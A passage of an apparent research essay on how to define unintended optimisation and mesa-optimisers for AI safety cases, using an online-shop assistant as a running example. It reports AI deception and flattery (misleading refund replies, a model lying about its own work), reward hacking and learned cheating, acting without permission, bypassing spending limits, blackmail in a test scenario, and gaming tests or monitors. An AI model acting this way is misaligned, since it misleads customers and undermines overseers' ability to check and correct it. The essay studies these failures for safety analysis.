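But people take precautions according to what they believe. A live electric cable is just as dangerous when an electrician thinks it is switched off, yet the mistaken belief makes an accident much more likely. Unintended optimisation can likewise be a separate cause of accidents without being a separate kind of harm. For the same reason, "unexpected" would often be a better word than "unintended". Developers who suspected that a network might search could prepare for that, even if they didn't want it to. Those who built a planner on purpose could still be unprepared when it planned in a situation where they expected a routine response.

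A related argument is that harm depends on what a system can do and what it is trying to achieve, so once an analyst knows both, the system's history adds nothing. The table of four cases fits this view, since the problems all appear in the right-hand column, although four hand-picked cases can't prove it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes a common mechanism in which models learn to aim for whatever features training consistently rewards, even if those features are only weakly related to the real goal. The survey connects this mechanism with goal misgeneralisation, and the mechanism seems to fit both the game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin and the coding agent that memorised its tests.

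Analysts rarely know a system's abilities and goals with any confidence, so its history is useful evidence about them. At present, this evidence mostly suggests that intended optimisers are more dangerous. Search that arises because it helps with a narrow task may be no broader than the task, as with the transformers' number-fitting. A model that developers have trained to finish many kinds of long projects is likely to have abilities that work almost anywhere. However, developers test planners for dangerous planning and are less likely to test a classifier for it.

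### Turner's case against the split

The second danger in the 2019 paper, inner alignment, depends on dividing alignment into an outer part and an inner part. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that this division makes alignment harder. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. Following the division, they would first write a function that grades plans by how many diamonds each seems likely to produce, then train the AI to care only about the grade. Turner objects that this AI would not care about diamonds at all. It would look for plans that got high grades by any means, and he is 95% confident that such graders will have flaws it can find. The falling gold scores in best-of-n are a mild version of the same problem.

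Turner prefers to think of a loss function as a chisel, which can shape a statue without resembling it. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by rewarding it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the goal. Turner also argues that human values don't match the brain's reward circuitry. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that earlier rewards helped to form, rather than maximising his reward. If so, the only values we know of that people can live with came from what would be a failure of inner alignment in the 2019 terminology.

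In the essay, Turner imagines a dialogue with a defender of the older view, who says that developers can control a reward function much better than they can control what a model learns from it. Turner agrees, but doesn't think this makes the reward function the right thing to reason about. He also concedes that the older view works well enough for chess, where the rules define winning exactly. The defender complains that Turner offers no concrete alternative, and Turner replies that a critic doesn't need one. That is logically fair, but if the loss doesn't determine what a model will value, developers may have less control over the result than they had hoped.

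Turner's argument weakens the idea of inner alignment more than that of unintended optimisation. If a model can have good values that don't match its loss function, a mismatch is not in itself a sign of danger. But developers who think of loss as a chisel still need to know what training has produced, including whether the network searches. Turner recommends the chisel view because it encourages people to make testable guesses about a network's internals.

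### When planning is the product

In 2019, learned search was mainly something that training might one day produce unintentionally, but developers now seek it deliberately. The agents in SpecBench, for example, wrote, tested and revised code over many steps, while an outer program chose which version to develop further. Optimisation by the main model in a modern system is therefore mostly intended. Developers expect such an agent to plan, but they can still be surprised by its aims, as when training on coding tests led to blackmail in an unrelated scenario, or by how far it goes to get a good score.

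That leaves the parts that developers still presume to be passive, such as predictors, classifiers and reward models. Hubinger and colleagues took their examples from reinforcement learning but thought that learned optimisation could in principle arise in other flexible systems. Whether current classifiers and reward models do any searching is an open question.

The question deserves to be taken seriously partly because many of these parts are language models. Gao and colleagues built their reward models from the same kind of network as the model being scored, plus a component that outputs a single number. Jose and Stastny used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, to judge transcripts and flag blackmail. A judge like this is passive because of the job it was given, and its weights may still contain all the planning ability its developers trained into it for other work.

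A reward model that reads one answer, returns one number and remembers nothing has few ways to pursue an objective. Its scores can still have a large effect, because another model trains on enormous numbers of them, and a small, consistent preference could shape how that model behaves. But a reward model with a fixed bias towards, say, long answers would have this effect without any search. Search would make the effect worse mainly if the reward model could recognise new circumstances and adjust its scores to suit them, for example by scoring differently when engineers were checking it.

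Developers can also be wrong to assume that a stage of training is harmless. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied models that learned by imitating worked solutions before reinforcement learning. If as few as 1% of the solutions involved cheating, the models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. This is a learned habit and may involve no search, but developers who believed that imitation would only teach the model to solve problems would have missed the source of the cheating.

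Engineers can't examine every component for hidden search, but they can ask whether their safety argument would still hold if a given component did search. It probably would for a spam filter whose worst decision loses an email, but it would fail for the payment checker, because the one-in-a-million figure depends on the checker's mistakes being independent. It would therefore be worth using probes and altered activations to look for a plan in the checker, or adding a second check that doesn't rely on the same network.

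## How broad a definition a safety analysis needs

Some developers have begun to write safety cases for their systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries already used such arguments. If a safety case claims that a system does no unintended optimisation, the value of that claim depends on how "optimisation" is defined. The definition determines which failures an analyst looks for and what the developer may declare absent.

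Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' messages. Customers can score each conversation from 1 to 5, and every month the shop retrains the model to imitate the conversations that scored 5. The shop wants the model to solve customers' problems, and it treats a high score as a sign that it has.

### From "no search" to "no steering"

The assistant could be steering someone towards a bad outcome even if a reviewer examines it with probes and altered activations and finds no sign that it compares possible replies.

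Some customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. The assistant either explains that there will be no refund or sends a soothing reply implying that one is on its way. 30% of the plain replies and 60% of the soothing ones get the top score of 5. At first, only 10% of the replies are soothing, so in 1,000 conversations, 100 soothing replies earn 60 top scores and 900 plain ones earn 270. The next training set consists of these 330 top-scored conversations, so 18% of its replies are soothing. If the assistant reproduces the mix it learns from, the ratio of soothing to plain replies doubles every month.

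| Retrainings | Share of soothing replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 6 | 88% |

After half a year, the assistant misleads nearly nine in ten of these customers. The reviewer could inspect all seven versions and correctly find that none of them searches. Customers compared the replies when they scored them, and the shop's training rule kept the ones that scored best. The reviewer wrongly assumed that only internal search can steer outcomes, when it is one of several things that can.

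The finding of "no search" could also be wrong, because the network might rank its options by a measure nobody thought to test.

### Three readings of the same assistant

On the narrow definition, the assistant optimises only if it does something like predicting how a customer would score several replies and sending the one with the highest predicted score. The main concern is then that it will find new ways to get high scores. If the shop lets such an assistant choose when to send the survey, the assistant might send it just after a discount code, or never send it to angry customers. It could do this on the first day, without any training on surveys, as long as it could predict the effect on scores.

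A wider definition covers any competent pursuit of a wrong goal, which is Shah's middle level. The assistant may have learned to please customers, which in training usually went together with solving their problems. Then a customer says he wants to keep using a recalled heater, and the assistant assures him, fluently and politely, that it should be fine. If the shop lets it issue refunds, the assistant may give one to everyone who asks. A habit of agreeing with people would be enough to produce both failures.

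The broadest definition also includes feedback loops, such as the drift towards soothing replies. A loop can also change who the customers are. Suppose 800 people with simple problems give an average score of 4.5 and 200 with difficult problems give 2.5, for an overall average of 4.1. If half of the second group stop using the shop, the average rises to about 4.3, although no reply has improved. Managers may then respond to the higher score by giving the assistant more work.

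The three readings require different evidence and suggest different remedies.

| Reading | Evidence required | A test | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search only | Candidate replies inside the network, and a ranking that affects which one it sends | Offer a tool that was absent from training and see whether the assistant immediately uses it to raise scores | Limit computation per reply; find the ranking and change it; restrict tools |
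| Competent pursuit of a wrong goal | Skilled behaviour in new conditions that consistently serves something other than solving problems | With the weights fixed, send messages in which pleasing the customer and helping them conflict | Train on such messages; pass risky topics to staff |
| Any feedback loop that pushes one way | A trend over several rounds, compared with what would have happened without the loop | Let the original version go on serving a random tenth of new customers | Stop retraining on scores; check a month later whether the problem stayed solved; count the customers who leave |

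None of these remedies fixes every problem. Limiting computation would not change the figures for soothing replies, because those replies take no planning. Ending the monthly retraining would stop the drift, but the assistant would still give the same bad advice about the heater.

### When almost everything is an optimiser

CeSIA's textbook chapter *Optimization* uses the word very broadly, applying it to training networks, searching for extreme outputs and reward hacking. It states that risks from optimisation "are everywhere in AI Safety". Its example of Goodhart's law is a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number produced.

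The comparison with the shop is fair, since both rewarded a poor measure. But an engineer who learns that the shop is an optimising system still doesn't know whether to look at the network, the survey or the managers. The broadest definition fits every shop, including this one before it bought any AI, because shops keep stocking whatever sells. It therefore can't help anyone tell a safe assistant from an unsafe one.

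The broad label is also little help in predicting how a system will behave in new conditions. Suppose average scores at three shops have risen from 4.1 to 4.6. One shop's assistant searches, another's has a fixed habit of pleasing people, and the third's drifts with each retraining. The shops now let their assistants close complaints. The searching assistant might start closing complaints before unhappy customers can score them. The people-pleaser would probably carry on much as before, and close a complaint whenever a customer seemed to want that. The third might change little until the next retraining, and then shift towards whatever had earned higher scores. Someone who knew only that all three systems optimise for satisfaction couldn't predict these differences.

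A broad definition also covers systems for which some remedies work less well. Hubinger hopes to examine the objective of a model that searches, but this is little help with the people-pleasing assistant, which may have no stored objective. The drifting assistant's objective is in the shop's rule for choosing training data rather than in the network, and it is easier to inspect there because any employee can read the rule.

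### What a narrow review misses

A review that looked only for search would miss the advice about the heater and the misleading replies about refunds. It could also leave the shop worse off than no review at all, if a manager read "no unintended optimisation found" and cancelled a monthly check of refund conversations. Companies also have an incentive to choose a definition that their own product passes.

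Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that failures without search tend to be milder, because habits are less likely to get past unfamiliar safeguards. That is a good reason to put more effort into looking for search, but not to report the other failures as absent. A shop that misleads most of its refund customers has a serious problem even if the problem can't spread.

### Demski's missing argument

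*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) discusses how hard it is to show that mesa-optimisers are absent and calls for more formal work on them. Demski saw the core of the inner alignment problem as the lack of a strong argument that training will not produce harmful optimisers, even in cases where one might expect such an argument to exist. He thought many people were instead disputing the stories in the 2019 paper that make the problem plausible. One person had told him, for example, that the analogy with evolution applies to systems trained to pursue rewards, so networks trained only to predict text should be safe. Demski replied that this rules nothing out, because researchers have little idea when mesa-optimisers can arise.

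His own case for concern uses very few assumptions:

1. A rich enough set of possible models contains some harmful optimisers, even if they are a small fraction of it.
2. Training narrows the set to the few models that score very well.
3. Some of the harmful optimisers score very well.
4. So there is some chance that training will produce one.

A researcher needs a definition of what to exclude in order to block the conclusion. Demski considered "internal search" too vague for formal work and suggested looking for "tight" definitions, by which he meant ones that include more than necessary. Ruling out everything such a definition covers also rules out the danger.

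Demski offered four candidates. The simplest treats every failure after training as a prediction error, whether or not an optimiser caused it. This is tight, since a strong enough guarantee against errors would exclude harmful behaviour of any origin. But a low error rate may not be a strong enough guarantee. If the shop's assistant answers a million messages a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes 100 mistakes. If they were spread at random, most might concern delivery dates. If all 100 went to people asking about the recalled heater, somebody could die, and the error rate would be the same. Demski's second candidate gives more weight to errors that matter more. Of the other two, one would exclude any model that does a lot of computation while in use, and the other any model that explicitly represents goals. He was unsure whether either is tight, and the example of the assistant that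 drifts towards soothing replies suggests that neither is, at least if the danger includes feedback loops.

Demski also explained why a preference for simple or fast models doesn't supply the missing argument. A harmful optimiser may not need a much longer description than a harmless predictor, even though it needs goals and planning as well as knowledge of the world. A model that predicts people must already describe goals and planning, and a short piece of added code might be enough to turn any model into a harmful one.

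Penalties on running time can also fail. A standard way of combining running time with description length treats each doubling of the running time as one extra bit of description. A program that takes 1,024 times as long is therefore penalised by only 10 bits, so a slow search is still favoured if it replaces more than 10 bits of stored rules. Researchers could make the penalty harsher, but Demski pointed out that a harmful program could spread its computation over a long period. An AI traffic controller, for instance, has to keep running for years anyway.

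### Agreement among a hundred models

One proposal avoids the need to recognise optimisers. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, had suggested earlier in 2021 that a system should keep many models, act only when they agree, and ask a person when they don't. The shop could train 100 assistants and send a reply only if all of them would send it. A single sound assistant could then block any bad reply, whether or not the others were optimisers.

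Demski raised several objections, including the cost of running so many models. He estimated that if each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs would give a high chance of safety. Ten runs would give a 65% chance that at least one model was safe, and reaching 99% would take 44 runs. He also doubted that the chances are independent. In the shop example, all 100 assistants would learn from the same customers' scores, so they would all pick up the soothing reply and agree to send it.

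He thought the decisive objection was that harmful models could still control when the system asks for help, and might pick a moment when asking is dangerous. Cohen replied that the person would then do what the sound models had predicted anyway, and that a model which wrongly disagreed would be detected and dropped. That answer is reasonable for slow decisions such as refunds, but less convincing where waiting for a person causes the accident, as in Demski's example of a self-driving car that asks for guidance during an emergency manoeuvre.

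### Replies to the prospectus

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to where Demski had placed the burden of proof. He wrote that there has to be some plausible case that misaligned optimisers will arise, because otherwise anyone who says "we can't rule them out" is singling out one possibility among many for no good reason. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point. He argued instead that mesa-optimisers are among the possible models and would score well in training, so it is natural to expect them. Ngo accepted this as a statement of the core concern.

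Ngo's objection matters even more for broad definitions, because they include more hazards that nobody can rule out. The shop can't prove that its assistant won't insult every customer on some particular date next year, but it has no reason to expect that. It has a reason to expect drift, since customers reward soothing replies twice as often as plain ones. The analysis should include a hazard only if there is evidence of that kind for it, or at least a mechanism that someone can describe.

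Hubinger was more optimistic about the work that Demski criticised. He argued that the biases of any real training method will probably favour harmful models, and that a training process designed so that the arguments for expecting this don't apply would be significant progress. He agreed that ruling out the arguments people have thought of might not be enough.

Wentworth argued that a training objective has no definite meaning apart from the data. For example, swapping "true" and "false" in a set of labels has the same effect as swapping them in the scoring rule. By this reasoning, the shop's target changes when difficult customers leave, although the formula for the average score stays the same. Wentworth would therefore reclassify most supposed inner alignment failures as failures to specify what people want, and keep the term "inner alignment" for cases in which something manipulates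 an imperfect search. Demski answered that a problem can belong to both categories. He also observed that everyone in the exchange seemed to agree that somebody had to solve the disputed part, and disagreed only about what to call it.

Adam Shimi replied that he wanted to define mesa-optimisers as learned goal-directed systems. He expected that fairly powerful ones could exist without any simple internal optimiser, and thought people should worry about those too. Demski agreed strongly. His main concern in the essay was already models that do well in training and then competently pursue unwanted goals once in use, a description that doesn't mention search. But he warned that a test for goal-directedness has to assume some model of the environment, and that a harmful system could appear harmless by exploiting the differences between that model and the real world.

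### The words in current safety documents

Recent documents from developers and governments mostly describe behaviour and outcomes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as a goal and includes guidance on investigating "misalignment incidents". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions and penalties for models that exploit their test environments.

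An action can be misaligned whether it results from a plan or a habit, so this wording covers the assistant that hands out refunds without permission. It fits the soothing replies less well, because each one looks polite and the harm is easiest to see in the trend. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out the period when a model is in use, which is when the shop's customers come and go.

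OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the company's approach to deployment. It refers to both "aligned behavior" and a model's "alignment properties". The second is a stronger claim, because a property should hold in situations that nobody has tested. The document also stresses monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out, but an assistant that has drifted towards soothing replies may have no such intention to write down.

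Other documents name goals or outcomes. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes one that calls for an "affirmative case" covering the risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals". That wording is close to the middle reading and leaves the reviewer to decide when a model has a goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups risks by severity, as "catastrophic" or "systemic". For some models used inside the company, however, it also separately identifies risks that arise when models get around oversight.

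Three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 with a more exact definition. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), a "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies wrote this definition for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but it can also be applied to the shop. It would probably cover an assistant that bypassed a spending limit to issue large refunds, regardless of the internal process that led it to do so, but it would not cover the loss of difficult customers, because no agent has broken a rule.

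A behavioural definition is practical because companies can act on it without settling any dispute about search. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems gave two reasons: the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. Testers can observe both behaviours, but if a model stops showing them in tests, testers can't tell from that alone whether it has changed its aims, lost a habit or learned to recognise the tests.

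### Listing broadly and explaining narrowly

One compromise is to use a broad definition when listing hazards and a narrow one when explaining how each hazard works. Demski's idea of a tight definition supports the first half of this, although he was looking for something to prove theorems about and did not propose the compromise.

Under the broad definition, proof that nothing about a shop's assistant was pushing outcomes in a harmful direction would be very reassuring, but finding some push is no cause for alarm, because nearly every product has one. Under the narrow definition, which requires internal search, a positive finding is informative because it gives engineers reason to expect new tricks in new conditions. Most of the hazards would remain even if no search were found.

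The compromise fails if people use the same word for the hazard and the mechanism. An engineer might report that the network does no optimisation, meaning search, and a manager might then cross "unintended optimisation" off the list of hazards, where it meant any harmful push. Separate words would help, such as "steering" for the hazard and "search" for the mechanism. To keep the list from growing without limit, each entry should name an outcome, the direction in which it might move, and what the analyst is comparing it with.

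For the shop, one entry might be "more refund customers misled than in the first month". The engineers can then investigate whether the cause is search, a habit or the retraining rule, and choose a remedy that fits. They should cross the entry off only when the share of misled customers has fallen and stayed down, whatever they have found in the weights.
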